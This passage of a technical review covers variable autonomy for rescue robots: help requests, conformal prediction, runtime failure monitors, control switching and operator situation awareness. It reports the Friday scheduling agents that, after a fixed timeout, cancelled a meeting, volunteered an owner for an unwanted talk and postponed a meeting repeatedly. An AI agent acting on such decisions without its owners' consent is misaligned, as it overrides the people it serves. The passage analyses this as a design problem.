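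The robot learns from approvals and refusals under verified autonomy, and from overrides or the lack of them under supervised autonomy. If a higher level of autonomy looks more efficient but people have not yet allowed it, the robot must request permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They recommend tight initial limits where failure would be serious and looser ones where it would be minor.

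In a test of the planner, a simulated robot delivered parcels on a campus. It had to cross roads with different amounts of traffic and pass through coloured doors, whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At first, the robot could handle these obstacles only under remote control or with approval. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. After 150 trips between the same two places, it carried out 87.5 percent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the operator.

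By then, after about 275 signals from the operator, the robot had chosen the most efficient suitable level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on that route. When each trip used a new route, it needed about 375 signals over 450 trips to do the same for the whole campus. The operator gave no extra lessons, since all the signals came from help the robot needed anyway.

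These numbers are small for a campus but large for a collapsed house, where a robot may meet each obstacle only once. The campus robot learned because it kept meeting the same doors. The method therefore suits repeated exercises, or a long mission at one site, better than a single search. The proof that it converges also assumes that the operator's responses eventually follow a stable pattern, which Basich and colleagues expect only if the robot's underlying abilities stay fixed. A robot that learns during the mission may not meet this condition.

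The method defines a robot's competence for an action as the level of autonomy it would choose as most efficient if it could predict the operator's responses perfectly. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is then only as competent as the operator believes it to be. An operator who refuses every request keeps a capable robot at a low level of autonomy, and a clumsy robot may reach a high level if the operator never watches closely enough to override it.

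A robot's perception also limits what it can learn about its own competence. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. The operator approves only push doors, but the answers look random to the robot. It will settle on a level of autonomy that fits doors in general, which is probably too cautious for some of them. In rubble, the unseen difference might be whether a slab is loose.

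### Scoring the plan itself

A robot in an unfamiliar place cannot wait for hundreds of responses, so another group of methods uses the planner's calculations to estimate how good a plan is before anyone comments on it. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) proposed scoring how a planner makes decisions and using the scores to find the limits of its competence.

The framework produces separate scores for five factors, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists as outcome assessment, solver quality, model quality, alignment quality and past experience. For a robot that has to cross a damaged hall, they correspond roughly to five questions:

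- Is the plan likely to produce an acceptable result?
- Has the planner found a good plan, or did it run out of time?
- Does the robot's map match the hall?
- Is the robot pursuing the goal that the operator meant?
- How did similar tasks go before?

Each score ranges from no confidence to complete confidence. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), experts do not have to assign a value in advance for every scenario the robot might meet. This helps in a hostile environment, where nobody could list every one.

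The operator also learns more from separate scores than from the white paper's single result. If the plan is risky because the hall is difficult, the operator may accept the risk or choose another route. If the planner ran out of time, the robot may only need another minute. A robot that reported only "competence 0.4" would leave the operator to work out which problem it had.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* shows how to compute outcome assessment and solver quality, partly by simulating how the robot would behave. These factors are easier for a rescue robot because it can calculate both within its own model of the world. But if the map shows a solid floor where there is a hole, every simulated crossing may succeed. The model quality score is supposed to reveal this error, but it is the hardest of the scores to obtain in a place nobody has surveyed.

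### Asking when several actions look right

Robots that take orders in ordinary language need a check earlier, when they interpret the order and choose the next step. A large language model can propose plausible steps but may assign high confidence to a wrong one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

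The KnowNo system first has a language model write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model scores each option as an answer to a multiple-choice question. These scores are often wrong as probabilities, so KnowNo does not treat them as such.

People calibrate the system beforehand by collecting a few hundred scenarios, marking the correct option in each, and recording the score that the model gave it. Suppose they have 400 scenarios and want the robot to succeed in 85 percent of new ones. They sort the scores of the correct options from high to low and take the 341st as the cut-off, because 0.85 × 401, rounded up, is 341. Ren and colleagues calibrate slightly more strictly, so that the target success rate holds with 99 percent probability for the particular set of scenarios they collected.

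During the mission, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the operator the remaining options and asks what to do.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and the operator tells the robot to close the valve by the door, but there are two valves there. The model gives the left valve 0.48, the right valve 0.35, a tap on the wall 0.12 and "something else" 0.05. Both valves are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the operator means. If the left valve had scored 0.81, the robot would have closed it without asking, because the scores add up to 1 and no other option could have reached 0.30.

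The cut-off depends on how the model scored the correct options during calibration. If it often gave them low scores, the cut-off falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks for help more often. A poor model can therefore still meet the target. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still reached the target rate, but it would have asked for help in 86 percent of their kitchen tasks, up from 67 percent.

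A mobile robot with an arm carried out the kitchen tasks. In one of them, it was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. With the target at 85 percent, the robot chose a correct plan in 87 percent of cases and asked for help in 67 percent. A simpler way of selecting options planned equally well but needed help in 81 percent of cases. Without any help, the robot chose correctly in only 62 percent.

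Although 87 percent of the robot's plans were correct, it completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and assumes that the robot has recognised the objects and can carry out what it chose. An operator could not rely on it for a warning that the gripper is about to slip off the valve. The guarantee also assumes that the operator gives the right answer, and this is less certain when the operator has only a dusty camera picture.

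The guarantee's target of 85 percent applies to all tasks together, including those in which the operator helped. Suppose a robot gets 100 orders, asks for help with 60 and carries out 40 alone. It can fail 15 times and still meet the target. If all 15 failures happened when it acted alone, it succeeded in only 25 of those 40 tasks, or about 63 percent. The guarantee does not include a separate success rate for tasks done without help, which is the rate that matters most for a variable autonomy system.

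### Alarms during the work

Once the robot is moving, it needs a check that runs continuously. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that takes everything the robot has observed and done so far and returns one number measuring how far the run differs from a successful one. If the number exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A good monitor raises few false alarms and catches failing runs early, but these aims conflict because a lower threshold brings both earlier alarms and more false ones.

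*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations, which predicts failures while the robot is running. The monitor needs only recordings of successful runs, so nobody has to risk damaging a robot to collect examples of failure.

The monitor combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar a picture is. A small neural network learns to reproduce the output of another network, whose random settings never change. It trains only on pictures from successful runs, so the two outputs are similar for familiar pictures and differ for unfamiliar ones. The second signal measures how uncertain the robot's next movement is. The robot generates many possible movements for the same picture, and the monitor computes their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread over the possible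 values.

Entropy works better here than the average distance between the movements. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may generate two tight groups of movements that are far apart, though either would work, while a robot without a usable plan generates widely scattered movements. The monitor adds up each signal over a short period, so one odd picture does not trigger an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into position) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the chair's starting position. The monitor learned from 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one. The table shows average results for different alarm rules, with alarm times given as a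 share of the task's maximum length.

| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Varies over time, no formal bound | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals are high | Varies over time, formal bound | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals are high | Constant, formal bound | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal is high | Constant, formal bound | 93% | 57% | 20% |
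| Either signal is high | Varies over time, no formal bound | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The rule in the last row catches every failure because it flags almost every run. The rule in the first row gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning, but it would still demand a lot of an operator. If 10 out of 100 runs fail, it catches about 9 of them and raises about 32 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are justified. If half the runs fail, nearly three quarters of its alarms are justified. The rule is therefore much more useful on difficult ground than on easy ground, where the operator will probably learn to ignore it.

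The monitor's scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it reached 0.96 for the chair but only 0.66 for sorting blocks. Its performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic failures, in which the robot's planned movements change abruptly, from failures of progress, in which it moves consistently without solving the task. Its monitor, Sentinel, uses statistics to detect erratic failures and a model that interprets images to check for progress. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) similarly found that two signals caught different failures and that only their combination was reliable across tasks. One signal worked well when the robot kept retrying the same action, as a wheeled robot might on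 a step that is too high.

Combining detectors does not solve the problem of false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that accepting an alarm from either detector may produce more false alarms, and the table above shows how many more there can be. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but the monitor may then miss a failure that only one of them detects.

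These monitors also differ in when they detect failures. Sentinel detects them as they occur, which is soon enough if the robot is turning in circles but too late if it is driving over an edge. *ActProbe* (2026), which reads only the robot's movement commands, raised alarms before a person could see the failure. On tasks that were new to it, it did 9 percent better than other methods on a standard measure of early detection.

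An early, correct alarm is worthless if nobody can act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) concludes that researchers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger, because predicting failures well is not enough. This agrees with the help-request inequality, in which the benefit of asking depends on what the operator can achieve. Most published figures for monitors measure how many failures they detect, but a rescue team would rather know how many failures the alarms prevented.

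### When the site differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction and the thresholds of many monitors rely on the mission resembling the calibration data, which it usually doesn't in hostile environments. A guarantee of 85 percent success applies only to scenarios of the same kind as those in the data. If the valve-closing robot's calibration data came from a clean training hall, the correct option may have scored below the 0.30 cut-off in 15 percent of cases. In smoke, this might happen in 40 percent of cases. The success rate with help would then fall to 60 percent, and the calculation would not reveal the drop because the cut-off would still be 0.30.

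The experiments by Römer and colleagues show a milder version of this. They set their formal bounds so that the monitor should wrongly flag between 1 and 10 percent of successful runs, but with the bounded, time-varying threshold it flagged 16 percent. The bound applies only to runs under calibration conditions, and the tests included changed objects and positions, which probably explains much of the difference. They also used the same runs to train and calibrate the monitor, although the proof strictly requires separate ones. The bound covers only false alarms, so even under ideal conditions it would not guarantee that the monitor catches any particular share of failures.

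*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) starts from SAFE, a 2025 detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At every step, SAFE uses a small network to convert the model's internal state into a risk score. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set from calibration runs.

To remedy this, they deliberately changed the calibration runs by adding distracting objects or clutter to the scene and rewording the instructions, then let the robot try again. They used both these runs and the original ones to train the detector and set its threshold. For the tests on a real robot arm, they also introduced new objects and tasks, different lighting and different starting positions.

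The next table gives the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The first column of scores shows what a detector would score if it always predicted failure.

| Robot model and setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
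| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases. But with π0 on the real robot, both detectors scored well below what always predicting failure would have scored. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because more than half of those runs did fail and the F1 score ignores successful runs that were correctly not flagged. The scores are also averages over nine threshold settings, so a well-chosen setting may do better. Still, an operator could not rely on a detector with these scores to decide when to stop watching.

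Unfamiliar conditions can also cause false alarms. A monitor that treats everything new as dangerous will raise alarms throughout a collapsed building, where everything is new, even if the robot could cross the rubble without difficulty. For comparison, Römer and colleagues tested an older method that reacts only to unfamiliar images, and it wrongly flagged about 76 percent of successful runs. They reduced this error by raising an alarm only when the robot's movements were also uncertain, but this would miss a robot that moves confidently in the wrong direction.

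Deliberate changes to the exercises help only if the team foresees the right ones. It can add dust, poor light and blocked doorways, but it may not think of a floor covered in wet insulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. They also found that, when real runs were scarce, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on the few real runs did better than one trained and calibrated only on those real runs.

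Another possible remedy is to recalibrate on site, for instance with the first few obstacles behind the entrance. But with N calibration scenarios, basic conformal prediction can guarantee a success rate of at most N/(N + 1), unless the robot keeps every option and always asks for help. Ten obstacles allow a guarantee of about 91 percent, and 99 percent would require 99 obstacles. Somebody also has to label the right answers, which took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for 400 simple scenarios and about four hours for tasks with several steps. Even then, the new cut-off is valid only if the rest of the building resembles the part near the entrance.

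Since none of these remedies removes the problem, a robot should treat an alarm as a reason to slow down or ask for help, even if alarms are often false, because a short stop does little harm on most ground. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, especially in a place that differs from the calibration data, and should not be enough by itself to give the robot more autonomy. The gate that Basich and colleagues propose is consistent with this, because it lets a robot fall back on a level that people already allow but requires a person's permission before the robot tries a higher one.

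## Who may switch control, and by what rule

An alarm from a robot's monitor has no effect until a person or a program changes who is in control. Designers can let the operator, the software, or both make this change.

### Three kinds of initiative

Suppose a radio call interrupts an operator who is steering the scouting robot by hand, and the robot stands still in a corridor it could cross by itself. Under human initiative, only the operator can change the level of autonomy, so the robot waits until the call ends. Under robot initiative, only the software can change it. The robot drives on, but the operator cannot take back the controls until the software returns them. Under mixed initiative, the software can start driving and the operator can overrule it at any moment.

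*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) uses Jiang and Arkin's definition of mixed initiative, in which people and robots seize or give up initiative during the mission. An initiative is one element of the mission, anything from motion control to the choice of goals. It is mixed "only when each member is authorized to intervene and seize control of it". A robot may therefore share the initiative for steering but not the initiative for choosing where to go. A robot that can only ask for help does not meet the definition.

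By this standard, the 2021 framework uses human initiative with advice, because the robot proposes a degree of autonomy and the operator chooses. Beyerer's demand that people must always be able to take control also rules out pure robot initiative but allows mixed initiative. There is a good argument for mixed initiative. If the link fails or the operator is overwhelmed, nobody is left to switch control, but software with the authority to do so could bring the robot back or carry on with the task.

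### Switching control and blending commands

Switching gives the robot one driver at a time. In blending, the robot combines the operator's command with its own at every moment, which is the shared control on the space agencies' list. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, express blending as

command = (1 − α) × U + α × P,

where U is the operator's input, P is what the robot predicts the operator wants, and α is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. If the operator steers 20 degrees to the left, the robot would steer 10 degrees to the right, and α is 0.25, the robot turns 12.5 degrees to the left.

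If α can only be 0 or 1, the formula describes switching, so *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as blending with a step function. The two still behave differently in practice. Suppose the operator wants to steer 30 degrees left to pass a pillar, and the robot's planner wants to steer 30 degrees right. Either plan works, but an equal blend drives the robot straight into the pillar. Blending also needs constant input from the operator, so it can make steering easier but cannot free the operator to do something else.

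The main design choice is how α, the robot's share of control, depends on the robot's confidence in its prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if α stays small even when the robot is confident, and aggressive if α is large even when it is unsure. In their study, eight people used their body movements to make a robot arm grasp the farther of two objects. The participants preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks but were split on easy ones. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used tasks of different difficulty, disagreed about whether users like autonomy. Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

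When the prediction is wrong, operators "fight" aggressive assistance and their workload goes up, according to *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021). Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can always steer out of a standstill unless the robot opposes every input with exactly matching force, but their proof does not cover collisions.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a way to divide control between an operator and a robot that learns from corrections. When the operator intervenes, the operator's share of control grows if the robot is in a situation unlike its training data, if the operator's and robot's commands disagree, or if the operator pushes the control device harder. The operator can therefore gain more control by pushing harder, which people tend to do anyway. The method changes the shares gradually so that the operator can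 react.

Blending and switching can also work together. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) presents a blending mode that steers around obstacles while giving the operator and the robot constant shares of control. The operator can turn this mode on with a button, or the robot can do so under mixed initiative. Blending is then one of several levels of autonomy, and the operator or the robot still has to choose when to use it.

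### When the operator does not answer

The inequality for help requests assumes that the operator answers. An operator busy with another robot may not answer, and if the link is broken, the request may never arrive.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in office software. Each researcher at the authors' institute had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, put its owner forward for presentations and ordered meals. Friday learned from its owner's answers when to decide alone and when to ask. At first, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday decide by itself if its owner didn't reply within five minutes.

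The results were sometimes worse. When the limit expired, one Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its owner for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, following a learned rule that did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

A fixed time limit, after which the robot acts without the operator's answer, fails because the robot is no better at making the decision than when it asked for help. The limit also turns the request into something like level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the computer goes ahead unless the person objects in time. This is acceptable if the robot's decision would be nearly as good as the operator's, but dangerous if the robot asked because it could not make the decision well.

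Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences that set who gets the decision, for how long, and what the software does in between. For example, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. A sequence may also contain a step D, which gains time by changing the arrangements with others. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides by itself only if the extra time also runs out. For the scouting robot, D might mean backing onto firm ground or searching the next room first.

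The best strategy depends on four things:

- how good each party's decision would be;
- how likely an answer is at each moment;
- how fast the cost of waiting grows;
- how much it costs to buy time, and how much time that gains.

The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operator's decision is worth 30 points more than the robot's, and that the operator has a one in five chance of answering in any given minute. The expected wait is then five more minutes, however long the robot has already waited. If each minute of waiting loses 2 points, the expected loss is 10 points, which is less than the 30 to be gained, so the robot should keep waiting. If water is rising in the cellar and each minute loses 8 points, the expected loss is 40 points, and the robot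 should decide for itself.

Scerri and colleagues find that the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely if the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer never changes. The second assumption is doubtful for a rescue robot, because a long silence makes it more likely that the link is broken, which is a reason to stop waiting. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance from the start that the request would not get through. With a working link, ten minutes of silence would occur only about one time in nine, so after ten minutes without an answer the chance that the link is broken has risen to about half.

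Giving the operator more time to answer helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. For example, backing the robot onto firm ground makes sense if the operator is busy with another robot. It helps little if the operator is about to answer anyway, or if the cable has been cut.

No single strategy was best in every situation, so Scerri and colleagues had a planner choose one for each decision. They report that it made thousands of decisions over several months and that these were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid or require particular actions. This option matters even more for a robot, because a ban on moving an injured person must still hold after every deadline has passed. However, the harm from delay is harder to estimate for a robot than for an office scheduling a meeting, because few commanders could say how much another minute matters to someone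 under the rubble.

### A switcher that measures lost speed

Strategies of this kind start when the robot detects that it faces a difficult decision. Chiou and colleagues built software for cases where neither the operator nor the robot asks for help, but whichever is driving does badly. Their robot has two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks a point on the map and the robot drives there.

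The switcher compares the robot's speed with an ideal. A route planner receives the map, but no information about obstacles missing from it, and continually computes how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error e(t) is this ideal speed minus the actual speed. Since brief errors are common and harmless, the switcher smooths them:

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t−1).

In the first version, control switches between the person and the software whenever E exceeds 0.07 metres per second.

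Suppose the robot stops and the error stays at 0.1 metres per second, the largest its acceleration limits allow. Starting from zero, E is 0.006 after one update, 0.046 after ten and 0.069 after 19. It crosses the threshold at the 20th update, when it reaches 0.071. A stop of five updates would raise E to 0.027. A steady error of 0.06 would never cause a switch, because the average cannot exceed the errors that go into it.

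Chiou and colleagues took the two constants from people's behaviour. They replayed recordings of an earlier experiment, in which only the operators could switch, and searched for the values that best reproduced when the operators switched. The switcher therefore imitates when people switch, which may not be when switching helps. The same researchers had found that operators also change levels out of personal preference, such as liking to be in control.

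In a pilot with a few participants, this version switched so often that it was intrusive and impractical. Chiou and colleagues concluded that it was too sensitive to drops in performance. This is probably partly because the error measures lost speed but not its cause, so a robot reversing out of a corner has the same large error as one its operator has forgotten.

The next version uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong to several categories to different degrees. An error of 0.07 metres per second, for example, is 67 percent "medium" and 25 percent "large". If the error is small or medium, the software leaves control where it is. If the error is large, it switches control unless the robot is reversing, because then the driver is probably trying to get free. When the rules conflict, the software follows the one that fits best.

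With the published categories, the rule for switching outweighs the others above about 0.074 metres per second. For a robot that is standing still or moving forward, the fuzzy version therefore acts much like a slightly higher threshold, and a stopped robot would trigger it after 22 updates instead of 20. The exception for reversing is probably the more important change, because it gives the switcher one piece of information about what the driver is trying to do.

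### The simulation experiment and its confound

Chiou and colleagues tested the fuzzy version with 16 people, who drove a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one zone, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner and hampered its autonomous driving. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were the same shape rotated or mirror images. The researchers told participants to prioritize this task over driving. When the software switched control, participants heard an alarm and a spoken message.

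| | Human initiative | Robot initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Collisions per run | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than human initiative, and participants found it easier. The differences in collisions could be due to chance. Yet the software made, on average, only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed initiative, and it made none for four of the 16 participants.

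Even a few switches could matter, because a set of shapes took participants more than half a minute, and a robot left in teleoperation would have stood still that whole time. Participants also said they trusted the software to do something useful if they neglected the robot, which may have let them concentrate on the shapes.

But practice is a simpler explanation. The figures for human initiative came from the same people in the same arena seven months earlier, so they had already practised the course and the shapes when they tried the new modes. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have affected the results.

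The comparison between robot and mixed initiative does not have this flaw, because every participant in the new experiment tried both, in varying order. Mixed initiative was 18 seconds faster, but its workload was slightly higher. The only difference was that in mixed initiative the operator could switch control as well. The experiment's soundest result therefore supports letting the operator switch, but provides little evidence on whether the software should also be able to.

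A follow-up by Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, removed the confound by putting ten people in a human-initiative group and ten others in a mixed-initiative group. Everyone drove the same simulated rescue course five times. The groups averaged 290.8 and 291.5 seconds on the first run, and 280.1 and 281.6 seconds on the fifth. Both groups improved with practice, and the type of initiative made no measurable difference. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not one of 44 seconds. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin conclude that learning partly explains the earlier advantage.

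Both simulations also made switching easier because the noise and the mental task never overlapped, so either the robot or the operator was always fit to drive. In a burning building, smoke may blind the laser scanner just when the operator is busy. The switcher would then pass control back and forth while both drove badly, because it cannot tell that the other would do no better.

### The struggle for control on a real robot

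Chiou and colleagues then tested the switcher on a real robot on one floor of a university building in Birmingham. From another room, twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, drove it through a corridor, two offices and an open area. They looked for hazard signs and for victims, with a toy meerkat standing for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, they had to mark what they had found on a paper floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

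This time, everyone tried all the modes, in varied order, within one experiment.

| | Human initiative | Mixed initiative | Teleoperation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | 366.3 s |
| Workload score | 25.9 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| Switches per run | 9.1 | 15.1 | none |
| Switches made by the software | none | 3.4 | none |

Human initiative was clearly faster than teleoperation alone, which is good evidence for variable autonomy itself. Mixed initiative fell between the two, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from either.

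The number of switches helps explain why the software brought no benefit. Some operators left the planned route to read a hazard sign up close, and others needed several attempts to get past the box. The software detected a lack of progress towards the goal and switched to autonomy, but the operators had not finished, so they switched back. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. The software had to wait a couple of seconds between switches, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

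The averages fit this account. Under mixed initiative, operators made about 11.7 switches themselves, 2.6 more than when they had sole authority. If the software had relieved them of switching, they should have made fewer. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed these runs, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

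The conflict arises because the operator and the software can overrule each other and may be pursuing different goals. The software was still measuring progress towards the middle of the office after the operator had decided to look at the sign. Chiou and colleagues suggest that software should predict the operator's intention, explain the reason for a proposed switch, and negotiate instead of taking over. An operator could then refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre.

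A simpler remedy would be to give the operator and the software unequal rights to switch control. The software could take control from an operator who has stopped steering, but would have to ask one who is still moving the joypad. This would have prevented much of the trouble in the office and kept the main benefit of mixed initiative, a backup for when the operator is absent or the link is down. Its weakness is that the software could warn but not overrule an operator who keeps steering badly. Chiou and colleagues did not test a lost link or an incapacitated operator, so their experiments cannot show whether the backup is worth having.

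Leaving all authority with the operator avoids the conflict. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in a laboratory where two robot arms take apart electric-car batteries. The operator types what to remove, and language models propose the order of work. The operator can edit the plan or take control at any time. This suits a workbench, where the arms can usually wait until someone is free.

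### Deriving the rule from costs

The constants in Chiou's switcher are set to match the behaviour of earlier operators, and its fuzzy categories partly reflect the designers' judgement. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, instead calculate when switching lowers the total cost of the task. In their method, Flip-Team, the person and the software share the goal of keeping that cost low. Each change of control has a cost h for the person, such as the effort of turning to the task, and a cost a for the software.

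The person has the higher authority. While the person is in control, the software can take over only if both agree. While the software is in control, the person can override it without its agreement, but does so only with probability p, the override propensity. This probability is high for an alert operator and low for a tired or very trusting one.

A simplified version with fixed costs shows how the rule works. Suppose the software is driving, and let G be the future cost the team would save if the person drove instead. Doing nothing saves 0. Relying on the person to override saves p × G − h on average. An agreed handover, which the software also requests, saves G − h − a. The best choice is the one that saves most. The table uses the costs from Banik and Hovakimyan's test, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2.

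| Gain from human control (G) | Alert operator (p = 0.7) | Inattentive operator (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Software carries on | Software carries on |
| 0.6 | Rely on an override | Software requests a handover |
| 0.9 | Software requests a handover | Software requests a handover |

The middle row shows the method's most useful idea, which is that with the same robot and the same difficulty, the software can skip the request if the operator is alert but should ask if the operator is not. Relying on an override is never the best choice if p is below h / (h + a), which is 0.6 here. For such operators, Banik and Hovakimyan's printed switching conditions do not match their own costs, which the table follows. At p = 0.3, the conditions require a handover as soon as G exceeds about 0.29, although the handover costs 0.5.

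Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a set altitude. Over 1,000 runs, its average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the software always did. These reductions of about 6 and 11 percent do not match the 35 and 47 percent given in the paper's conclusion. A rule that switched to the person whenever the drone was too far from its target had a cost of 55.3, which was worse than never switching. A threshold on the error also did badly in the Birmingham pilot, although the drone test tried only one threshold.

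In this test, a formula stood in for the person, steering faster than the software but at a higher cost. Flip-Team was given all the costs in advance, as well as how p would vary during the descent. The task lasted three seconds, and control switched 1.8 times on average. A real operator could hardly notice a problem, take over and hand back control in that time, and the model leaves out the time a person needs to understand the situation after taking over. Banik and Hovakimyan leave tests with real people to future work.

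Outside a simulation, the software would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the operator overrides the software without being asked to take over. This count depends on the robot's performance as well as the operator's alertness. An attentive operator has no reason to override a robot that is performing well, so the estimate of p falls and the software treats the operator as inattentive. Learning makes this problem worse, because as the robot improves, a lack of overrides becomes weaker evidence of whether the operator is still watching.

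## What an operator needs in order to take over

An operator may be watching the screen and still be unable to take over well. Suppose the scouting robot has driven itself for forty minutes and then stops on a heap of rubble with one track in the air. The operator must work out what the robot is resting on and which way it will tip, then steer it by hand for the first time that day. Under the 2021 rule, the robot handles everything it can without help, so the operator gets the hardest moments with little practice in between, and becomes less prepared for them as the robot improves.

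### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The operator in this example lacks situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening around the robot and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition became standard, divides it into perceiving, understanding and projecting. An operator first has to perceive the relevant facts, for instance that the camera picture is tilted and the left motor is drawing too much current. Understanding means working out what these facts mean together, perhaps that a cable has caught the left track. Projecting means foreseeing what comes next, such as the robot tipping over if it reverses. An operator who only perceives can read every value on the screen and still give the wrong command.

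Beyerer and colleagues want the situation awareness component of their architecture to give the operator the necessary information in a suitable form, and early enough to understand quickly what is happening on site. They do not say how quickly, or how a team could check that the operator has understood.

This gap matters because the component delivers information, which secures only the first of Endsley's three parts. A wall of live camera pictures might meet the requirement even if the operator had no idea why the robot stopped. A stricter requirement would state which questions the operator must be able to answer, and how soon. For example, the operator might have to name the obstacle and the robot's next planned movement within 20 seconds of a help request. Endsley's own test is similar. The experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the situation.

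### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation leaves people unprepared. It describes designers of process plants and flight decks who think people are unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

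Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new value. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After only watching for a long time, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reaction comes from the fault or from their own clumsy input. Someone steering a robot over rubble has the same problem when the robot lurches, because the track may have slipped or they may have pushed the stick too far.

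Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to get a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who control a process keep predictions and decisions about it in their heads. These are more useful than raw readings but take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm can use only minimal information.

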